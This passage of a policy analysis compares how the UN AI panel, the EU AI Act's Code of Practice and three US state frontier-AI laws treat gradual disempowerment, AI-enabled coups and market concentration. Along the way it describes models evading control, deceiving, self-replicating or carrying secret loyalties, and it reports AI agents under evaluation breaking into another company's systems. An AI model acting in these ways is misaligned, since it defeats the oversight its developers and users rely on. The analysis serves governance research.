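The Panel ends its report with a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is how individual use of AI leads to society-wide effects, such as less civic participation or weaker social cohesion. The existing evidence consists of figures on how much people use AI products, records of harms, and case studies. The Panel writes that this evidence "captures snapshots" and misses "the cumulative trajectory".

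This gap matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment. Each step in that process could look harmless or even helpful, and people's loss of influence would be visible only when the steps were considered together. Even a well-designed survey of chatbot users in one year cannot reveal this. Researchers would need to measure the same institutions repeatedly over many years. The Panel does call for better official statistics and wants AI developers to give statisticians more access, but the purpose of these recommendations is to track jobs, wages, productivity and income.

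Even so, the gap the Panel describes differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues would want filled. The Panel asks how the effects of individual people's conversations with AI systems add up, while *Gradual Disempowerment* starts with employers and governments that no longer need people.

The economics chapter comes closer to that starting point. It cites a scenario in which machines eventually do all work. Output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and once machines perform around 80% of tasks, workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. The Panel then asks what would happen to tax systems that depend on wages. It treats the lost tax revenue only as a budget problem, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss also removes a reason for governments to listen to citizens.

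The Panel does discuss one loss of influence in detail, that of countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services. They may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards, and a supplier could pressure them by withdrawing computing power. In these cases, though, control passes to people in foreign companies and governments, whereas gradual disempowerment means that people in general lose control. The Panel covers several parts of that risk but doesn't describe the risk itself, so gradual disempowerment gets no level. This is a close call, because a reader could count the passage on cumulative effects as a description of the risk and put it at level 1.

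### Why concentration gets so much room

Bengio leads both international assessments, so the difference between them probably comes more from their mandates and members than from their leadership. The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The UN Panel has to cover opportunities, risks and impacts, and its mandate grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that ties AI to development and human rights. The UN regularly deals with unequal access to technology, and concentration is an obvious part of that.

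The Panel's membership is further evidence of this. The Panel lists 36 of its 40 members under countries other than the United States and China. Those countries together have 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Dependence on a few foreign firms is already a problem for most of their governments, while a takeover by misaligned AI is still hypothetical. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio told reporters that member states asked many questions about concentration of power, the AI divide and sovereignty when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June.

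The need for agreement may also have favoured market concentration over the two newer risks. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to accept them. They could agree on a market share fairly easily, but a theory about how societies might lose influence over decades would have needed more negotiation. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

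Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes the wider difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence. Independence is especially important for findings about firms and governments that have an interest in the result.

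### Criticism of the UN's own plans

The most direct criticism comes from Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) accepts the panel's warning about concentration but argues that the UN is making the problem worse. The UN wants AI to spread quickly in poorer countries, which requires investment, equipment and expertise from the companies that already dominate the industry. A country could build its own data centres and still need NVIDIA chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services, and OpenAI's models. McNeil raises the same concern about a proposed Global Fund on AI, which might rely on those firms donating computing time and training.

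The Panel attributes the idea of the fund to the UN Secretary-General and writes only that such financing "may help", so McNeil overstates the fund's role by calling it the Panel's proposed response. The Panel also distinguishes access to AI from control over it, which is part of McNeil's argument. It sees some advantage in open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the company that made them cannot later withdraw access. But these models still need chips, whose supply depends on three near-monopolies.

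The co-chairs had given a partial answer three weeks before McNeil's article appeared. When reporters asked what governments should do about concentration, Ressa replied that the Panel documents the problem and leaves decisions to states. Bengio added that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. This explains why the report has no plan for breaking up or sharing control of AI infrastructure, but it is less convincing as a defence of the remedies the report does favour, and McNeil's point that such choices are political is fair. The Panel writes that investment in underserved languages "is needed" and lists ways to attract private money for local infrastructure.

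Another objection, made in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), is that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The omission is only partial, since elsewhere the Panel names dominant companies and blames harm on design and deployment decisions. But the objection applies well to the Panel's warning about authoritarian capture, where the Panel never identifies who would do the capturing.

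### The Global Dialogue and the first brief

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of the report's main lessons, and Bengio said commercial and geopolitical interests were largely determining the speed and direction of AI. The meeting then split into four themes, which ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists as opportunities, AI divides, safety and human rights. None was specifically about concentration. The discussion of divides came closest, with speakers calling for long-term investment so that countries could build and govern AI themselves. That would help countries catch up, but wouldn't necessarily limit the power of the leading firms.

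McNeil notes an earlier example, in which a UN advisory body warned about concentration in 2023 but the warning was largely missing from the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted in 2024.

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. A slow, voluntary handover to AI systems would not meet that definition as long as people could still switch each system off. In July, the Panel had suggested topics for later briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and the effectiveness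 of governance instruments, but not the concentration of power.

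## The European Union's list of systemic risks

The European Union, unlike a scientific panel, can require companies to act on a danger. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, obliges companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how they can meet that duty. The Code lists concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, but a company may set it aside after considering it.

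### The legal definition

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer, through businesses that build products on the model, to the people who use those products.

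High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Because the definition is relative, a capability that puts a model at the frontier this year may be common in two years.

Article 55 requires the providers of such models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level". It contains no closed list, so a provider cannot ignore a risk just because it is unlisted. Recital 110 gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or to public and economic security. It also notes the risks that international bodies had identified by then, including deliberate misuse, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, hacking, discrimination and disinformation.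 The recital does not mention concentration of power or a general loss of human influence, although a coup would harm democratic processes.

The wording leaves room for dispute. In a paper announced in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis examines unclear terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" and asks whether companies will exploit the ambiguity. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website devoted to the Act, argues that the European Commission, which enforces these rules, should state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

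A narrow reading could exclude gradual disempowerment and market concentration. Both could easily harm "the society as a whole", but it is much harder to show that either is specific to what the most advanced models can do.

### How a company compiles its list

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turned the definition into a procedure. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both international scientific assessments, chaired one of the working groups. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways. Signing does not conclusively prove that a company complies.

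Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 provides five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, as well as "risks from concentration of power".

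The signatory next analyses each candidate, using Appendix 1.2 for the nature of the risk and Appendix 1.3 for its possible sources. It then decides which candidates are systemic risks of its model. Whatever it decides, it must also add the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

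Suppose a company is about to release a model that can do most of the work of a government office with little supervision. Its risk team might list concentration of power as a risk, because a minister could use the model to replace officials who would refuse an improper order. If the team then decided that cheaper models already allow this, and so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it could stop working on that risk. It would still have to assess the risk of chemical weapons, even if it were quite sure that the model was useless for making nerve agents.

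### What each position requires

For every risk it identifies, a signatory has to write scenarios, gather background information, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It must also set out in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead until it has made it acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model.

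These duties always apply to the four specified risks. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company chooses the tiers but must specify the safeguards each one requires. The four risks therefore go beyond level 3, a required assessment, and reach level 4, a limit that triggers measures.

A company has the same duties for concentration of power only if it identifies it as a systemic risk. Otherwise its duties are light. It has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A company that ruled out concentration of power should therefore have some record of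 that decision.

"Will draw upon" is firmer than "may consider", so a strict reader could argue that every example has to go on the initial list. Even then, the company could reject an example without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. Power concentration is therefore at level 2 in the Code. So are AI-enabled coups, because the Code does not narrow the phrase "concentration of power" and a coup is its most abrupt form. But the Code does not use the word "coup", and a company could discuss concentration of power at length without considering coups.

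For risks outside the specified four, Measure 4.1 lets a company use other criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable if capability tiers are unsuitable. A company can therefore assess concentration of power under the Code without a measurable capability threshold. The lack of a threshold would become a problem if someone proposed moving the risk to Appendix 1.4, where measurable tiers are compulsory, because someone would then have to define what a model must be able to do before it endangers the distribution of power.

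### The three risks against Appendix 1.2

Appendix 1.2 is the closest the Code comes to a test for whether a risk counts as systemic. Its three essential characteristics restate the legal definition. Its six contributing characteristics also inform the decision, but the Code does not specify how many a risk needs or how much each one counts. The ratings below are an unofficial interpretation.

| Characteristic | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup | Market concentration |
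|---|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | | | |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful | Yes | Mostly no |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes | Yes, if the effects reach the Union | Yes |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes | Yes for secret loyalties, no for exclusive access | Yes |
| **Contributing** | | | |
| Increases with model capabilities | Yes | Yes | Partly |
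| Increases with model reach | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| High velocity | No | Yes | No |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes, if the theory is right | Probably | Partly |
| Asymmetric impact | No | Yes | Partly |

High velocity means that harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond. Asymmetric impact means that a few people or events can set off disproportionate harm. Both fit a coup well but not gradual disempowerment, which takes years and involves millions of ordinary decisions by employers, officials and consumers. But it has the other four contributing characteristics, at least as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. It gets worse as models improve and as more people use them, it spreads between the economy, culture and the state, and people may lose the means of reversing it. Harmful manipulation, one of the specified risks, need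 not be fast either.

The greater obstacle is whether gradual disempowerment is specific to high-impact capabilities. It arguably is, because the process needs AI that can replace human judgement nearly everywhere, and the most advanced models would presumably be the first able to do so. But businesses would do much of the replacing with cheaper models, some of them a few years old. The capabilities of those older models would no longer match the frontier, so they would no longer be high-impact as the Act defines the term.

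The Code's procedure works through one model at a time, so it can miss risks that several models create together. This problem is less obvious in the Act, where Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models", in the plural, and Article 55 does the same for their development and use. The Code asks each signatory to identify the risks "stemming from the model". A company could honestly report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because its customers would switch to a rival's. Each of its competitors could report the same, and nobody would have assessed the models' combined effect. The plural in the Act may be ordinary drafting, but that would not change the Code's procedure.

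The Code does give some support for including slow harms. One of its recitals invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks on which the scientific data are incomplete, and tells signatories to take the "extrapolation of current adoption rates" into account when identifying risks. That is a sensible way to study gradual disempowerment, since the harm would come from widespread adoption rather than from any one release.

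AI-enabled coups meet most of the criteria in the table. The scenarios in the Forethought report require AI that surpasses top experts, so the link to high-impact capabilities is strong. A secret loyalty could spread through the value chain with every product built on the model. Exclusive access does not spread this way, because a company head who keeps the strongest system for personal use does not pass it on. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but a model that stays inside the company may never reach that point. Signatories must still carry out lighter checks during development. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the robot soldiers in Forethought's military example.

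Market concentration clearly affects the Union market, and a fault in a dominant model can spread through everything built on it. But a few firms dominate mainly because chips, data centres and training runs are expensive, and testing what a firm's model can do would not reveal the firm's market share.

### Loss of control of a model, and manipulation by someone

Two of the specified risks might seem to cover gradual disempowerment. One is loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues define as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes they list include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. These are features of a model that has escaped, or might escape, its operators' control.

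In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over institutions such as banks and ministries, though these institutions may keep full control of their models. A bank can still switch off its lending system, and a ministry can still change its drafting assistant. The definition might cover cases where a society depends so heavily on a model that turning it off would do too much harm, since the Code calls for a purposive reading, one that follows the aim of the text. But a company would have to read the definition very broadly to include these cases, because the model could still be turned off.

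Harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This includes some of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns. The definition would cover a model that steered the politicians it advised towards its developer's interests, or a campaign of personalised messages that voters did not recognise as an attempt to influence them.

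The words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim. Cultural drift can happen without one, as the spread of the "Sydney" persona showed. The definition also would not apply if a parliament relied on honest, accurate AI advice until its members could no longer judge laws for themselves. The Code therefore assigns no level to gradual disempowerment. A company could place it under "Risks to society as a whole", but that heading does not describe it.

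### Company insiders and a model's loyalties

The Code's security rules come closer to the coup scenarios than its list of risks does. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The glossary's examples of hostile insiders include "senior management" and a senior member of the research team, along with disgruntled employees, industrial spies and models that copy themselves out of the company.

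Under Appendix 4.4, signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who can access unreleased model parameters, also called weights. They train staff to recognise and report insider threats, isolate models so that they cannot escape, and check training data for signs of tampering. Appendix 4.5 adds periodic tests of staff integrity. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

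The check for tampering is relevant to secret loyalties because a careful review could find examples that someone had slipped into the training data to make a model serve them covertly. The review would be less useful against a company head with authority over both the data and the reviewers.

Exclusive access is mostly outside these rules. The security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but a chief executive normally has permission to use the company's models. Measure 8.1 partly addresses this gap by making a board or other independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk. The Code also lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Both could help if an executive began to misuse a model, provided the board was willing to act and staff knew what was happening.

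Another provision, Measure 7.1, concerns AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, such as the robots in Forethought's military example. It requires a signatory to tell the AI Office how it intends its model to rank different kinds of principles and instructions, and on which topics the model should refuse to follow instructions. Appendix 1.3 also lists "lawlessness", a model's tendency to disregard legal duties, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Neither provision requires a model to refuse to help with a coup, but an official who read the Model Report could see whether the company had thought about conflicting orders, at least for a civilian model.

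### Three drafts and a final text

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over several months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. The list of compulsory risks shrank from six to four during drafting.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to treat as systemic | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, for example by considering human agency or economic stability |
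| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to considering others, including reliance on a small number of models and risks to human agency |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation; loss of control | An appendix of risks "for potential consideration", including fundamental rights |
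| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Examples that signatories "will draw upon", including concentration of power |

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In some ways, this draft was the most open to slow harms. It described risks along several neutral dimensions, including whether a risk was sudden or gradual and whether it was driven by a state, a group, an individual, an AI agent or no clear actor. Under persuasion and manipulation, the drafters included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which can happen without anyone intending it. The final definition of harmful manipulation includes neither.

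The AI Office then surveyed participants, asking among other things which risks should be prioritized for addition to the main list (AI Office, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Answers could be up to 500 characters long.

In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the neutral dimensions gave way to considerations for choosing risks. High velocity and asymmetric impact were among them, and both survive in Appendix 1.2. The drafters also gave practical considerations, which are the clearest published account of what they were looking for:

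- **Coverage.** Major international frameworks recognise the risk.
- **Assessable at the level of model providers.** Methods exist, or someone could reasonably develop them, and the company that makes the model can use them to reach a meaningful result.
- **Established practice.** Companies, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess parts of the risk.

Market concentration would have met the coverage requirement, because the drafters' examples of international frameworks included the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had a section on it. It would have been less likely to meet the requirement that a model provider be able to assess the risk. A company knows its own sales and can estimate its competitors', but competition authorities are better placed to judge the market as a whole.

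Gradual disempowerment would probably have failed on all three considerations at that point. Kulveit and colleagues did not publish their paper until a month later, no major framework had adopted its argument, and there was no accepted way to measure the risk. AI-enabled coups were in a similar position, although testers already had some methods for finding hidden goals in models.

The requirement was less strict than it looks, because the drafters accepted that a company might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. A risk that mainly governments could remedy could therefore still qualify. The drafters also said they wanted to leave room to add risks as these became "more defined and actionable". The practical considerations do not appear in Appendix 1.2 of the final Code.

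The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It dropped large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list and put other harms to fundamental rights in an optional appendix. The drafters accepted that these harms were serious but thought other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as data protection law and the Digital Services Act, would deal with them better. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, quotes and rejects that reasoning in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that existing laws do not cover the rights risks that come from general-purpose models.

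In a joint letter published that month (CDT, 2025), civil society groups objected that fundamental rights now appeared only for information. They said this would make the Code a poor model for future technical standards and put it at odds with the international scientific consensus.

The argument that other laws will address these risks is strongest for market concentration, since competition authorities can already block mergers and punish abuses of dominance. It is weaker for coups. Criminal and constitutional law forbid them, but these laws mostly apply after the fact and depend on institutions that a successful coup would disable. No body of law obviously covers gradual disempowerment. Labour, tax and election law each deal with part of it, but none is about people's overall influence.

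Industry objections, by contrast, were that the list demanded too much. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, Hugging Face complained that even four compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four and wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns. If some companies already found loss of control too speculative, gradual disempowerment would have been harder to justify. The objection has some merit, because every compulsory risk costs money to assess and a small developer has few people to do it. But the Code allows small companies simplified ways to comply, and a developer with only modest models does not have to carry out these assessments.

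Concentration of power is not in the risk lists of the first two drafts, so the drafters added the phrase after the second draft. The final Code gives no reason for the addition. Forethought's report on coups came out in April 2025, three months before the final Code, but the timing alone does not show that it influenced the drafters. Appendix 1.1 lists concentration of power in the same sentence as discrimination and privacy, so it now has the same standing as they do.

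The final appendix omits two related phrases from earlier drafts. The first two drafts mentioned risks to "human agency", the closest either came to naming gradual disempowerment. The second draft also mentioned single points of failure that arise when whole systems rely on a small number of models. Market concentration therefore gets no level in the final Code, though this is a close call, because economic control is a form of power and a company could reasonably discuss it under that heading. Under the second draft, it would have reached level 2, at least as a question of reliability.

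### What signatories publish

Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it assesses risks and what it does when a model reaches one of its tiers. The AI Office receives the full version, and signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details from the summary that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. The same rules apply to Model Reports.

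This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how signatories have treated concentration of power. A company's published framework would answer the question if it listed concentration of power as an identified risk, but an omission could mean either that the company considered the risk carefully and rejected it or that it went straight to the four compulsory risks. The explanation of how the company compiled its list goes in the Model Report, and the published summary only has to outline the results.

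METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published an example of such a framework for a hypothetical developer. The example is based mainly on the Code and has placeholders for the developer to fill in. METR warns that following it may not ensure full compliance. Templates save work, but they may also influence which risks companies include. Risk teams can copy and adapt a section on cyberattacks, but for concentration of power they would have to design the scenarios, the tests and the limit themselves, often with their own managers as possible culprits.

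### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, require access to a model, or order a company to recall one.

In a note attached to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might eventually fit better in its own guidelines, because the definition must be the same for companies that do not sign the Code. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the guidelines that the Commission had published by 20 July 2026 cover prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, the scope of the rules for general-purpose models, high-risk classification and transparency. None is a list of systemic risks, so for signatories the Code's appendices remain the main reference.

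The European Commission's AI Act help page gives some guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the page, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as one with systemic risk. Providers must then consider autonomous use in their risk management. The guidance covers what a model can do and does not address how much work or authority a society has handed to such models.

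The AI Office could give all three risks more weight without rewriting the Code. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its advisory Scientific Panel of Independent Experts when they compile their initial lists of risks. Every signatory would therefore have to consider an official notice about gradual disempowerment, although each could still decide that its own model did not pose the risk. The AI Office could also ask signatories for their records on concentration of power and compare their reasons for leaving it out.

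Adding a fifth specified risk would take longer. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) noted in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office may encourage updates to reflect "emerging systemic risks", but that signatories would have to sign any new version. They also wrote that a gap in the Code does not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On that view, a company with good evidence that its model was helping someone seize power could not defend itself by pointing out that coups are missing from Appendix 1.4.

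## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have set rules for companies that build the most advanced models. Their laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that covers only single incidents causing deaths, serious injuries or loss of property on a large scale. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and can include harm to society as a whole.

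California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act dates from the same year, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the original text. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed that bill by 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

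All three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois.

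### What counts as a catastrophic risk

| Part of the definition | Requirement in all three states |
|---|---|
| Link to the developer | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm |
| Deaths or injuries | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or else the damage below |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property; a fall in the value of shares does not count |
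| Single incident | Required |
| Listed conduct by the model (at least one) | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of its developer or user |
| Exclusions | Information that is publicly accessible elsewhere; lawful activity of the federal government; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

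The table uses the version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the enacted definition as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

### A coup by a developer's leadership

Suppose the head of an AI company and a few trusted colleagues use the company's strongest model, which it never released, to seize a national government. The model plans the operation, drafts the orders and runs the robots that replace reluctant soldiers. The definition covers a developer's own use of a model, even an unreleased one.

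A coup that killed more than 50 people would pass the casualty threshold. A bloodless coup might still pass the damage threshold if the plotters took over banks or a state treasury, because "property" includes intangible property. But losing an elected government or the right to vote is not a loss of property.

The list of conduct is a greater obstacle. It omits treason, insurrection, kidnapping and election fraud, and it covers murder and extortion only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Robots that fired on a crowd might fall within the definition if they acted alone, but not if a plotter directly commanded them, because the plotter would be providing oversight. An attorney general could argue that oversight by criminals isn't meaningful, but the phrase seems to be about whether a person was in charge, whatever their intentions.

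The model also would not be evading its developer's control as long as it obeyed the people who run the company. A model with a secret loyalty could, however, evade its user's control. If an army bought equipment that secretly served the company's head, the model would be evading the army's control once the equipment stopped obeying the army. It is less clear whether a model would be evading its developer's control if a chief executive used it against the board's instructions, because the developer is normally the company, not the person who runs it.

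The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it might not cover a coup from inside the government. In one of Forethought's examples, a president replaces officials with loyal AI systems and the courts allow it. Each step might count as lawful, at least until a later court decided otherwise. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

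Some coups would still meet the definition, such as one in which the model ran a cyberattack by itself and more than 50 people died. But the company would then have to assess the cyberattack, which it could do without considering who might gain power from it. AI-enabled coups get no level in the three laws.

### Ten years of decline with no incident

Suppose companies and ministries hand most of their work to AI over ten years, and no model disobeys an order or attacks anyone. Wages fall, and officials pay less attention to voters.

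The definition excludes gradual disempowerment because it requires a "single incident", but deleting those words would not be enough to include it. Lost influence is neither an injury nor damage to property, and drafting a budget or approving a loan is not on the list of model actions. Like the EU Code's procedure, the definition also applies to one developer's model at a time, so it would miss the combined effect of many models.

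The severity limits are less of an obstacle. In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer afford necessities, and deaths could run far above 50. But "single incident" probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, which would exclude slow deaths. A lawyer might argue that the phrase limits only property damage, because it comes directly after those words. The list of conduct follows "single incident", however, so it too would then apply only to property damage, and legislators are unlikely to have meant deaths to count no matter what the model had done.

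Market concentration does not fit the definition either. Overcharging could cost customers more than $1 billion without involving any of the listed conduct. If a model that many services rely on failed, that could be a single, very expensive incident, but it would count only if it involved listed conduct, such as a cyberattack.

Gradual disempowerment and market concentration therefore get no level. The listed dangers reach level 3 because large developers must assess them. Once a company has set its thresholds, they reach level 4 in practice, because the law requires the company to follow its own framework.

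Changing the definition of "catastrophic risk" would take new legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

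### Why legislators wrote it this way

SB 53 followed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047 would have required operators of computer clusters to know who their customers were and to be able to shut down the computing power used to train an advanced model. The committee also proposed compulsory third-party audits from 2028. SB 53 requires none of these measures. It mainly obliges companies to disclose what they do, and an earlier draft set no particular standards for their safety plans, according to another Assembly analysis. After the veto, legislators were probably reluctant to add more contested risks.

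Expert advice also favoured disclosure. In June 2025 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Incident reporting works best for harms that happen at an identifiable time. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and it is hard to say when a decline over ten years would count as discovered.

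Another reason is that an attorney general has to prove a violation in court, and deaths, sums of money and familiar crimes are much easier to prove than a loss of influence. The laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If catastrophic risk included the loss of people's general influence over society, a developer's optimistic remark about AI and jobs could lead to a lawsuit.

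The exact numbers seem to have been more negotiable. The Assembly's analysis of the earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 deaths, while the final law sets it at 50 deaths and serious injuries combined.

These reasons are convincing for gradual disempowerment but less so for coups. Legislators could have added the unlawful seizure of a government to the list of crimes, and a court could probably recognise such a seizure about as easily as extortion. Legislators may not have considered the possibility, or they may have thought a state law on AI companies was the wrong place for it.

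The New York and Illinois laws are little independent evidence that the narrow definition is right. Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The eventual compromise used much of California's wording. Illinois legislators followed the other two states at the urging of industry lobbyists, in the hope of creating a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Matching laws let companies satisfy all three states with one framework, but they also make it harder for any one state to add a risk, because that would break the common standard.

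### Provisions that could help indirectly

Other parts of the laws could expose some abuses of power, even though the definition leaves those abuses out.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
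| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes, if funded | No | No |

The rules on internal use are relevant to exclusive access. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official who read these summaries might learn that a company had a powerful unreleased model. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and the example in the law is a model getting around oversight, not an executive doing so. The public cannot obtain the summaries through records requests.

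Frameworks must also explain how a company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". This requirement has the same strengths and limits against secret loyalties as the EU Code's security rules.

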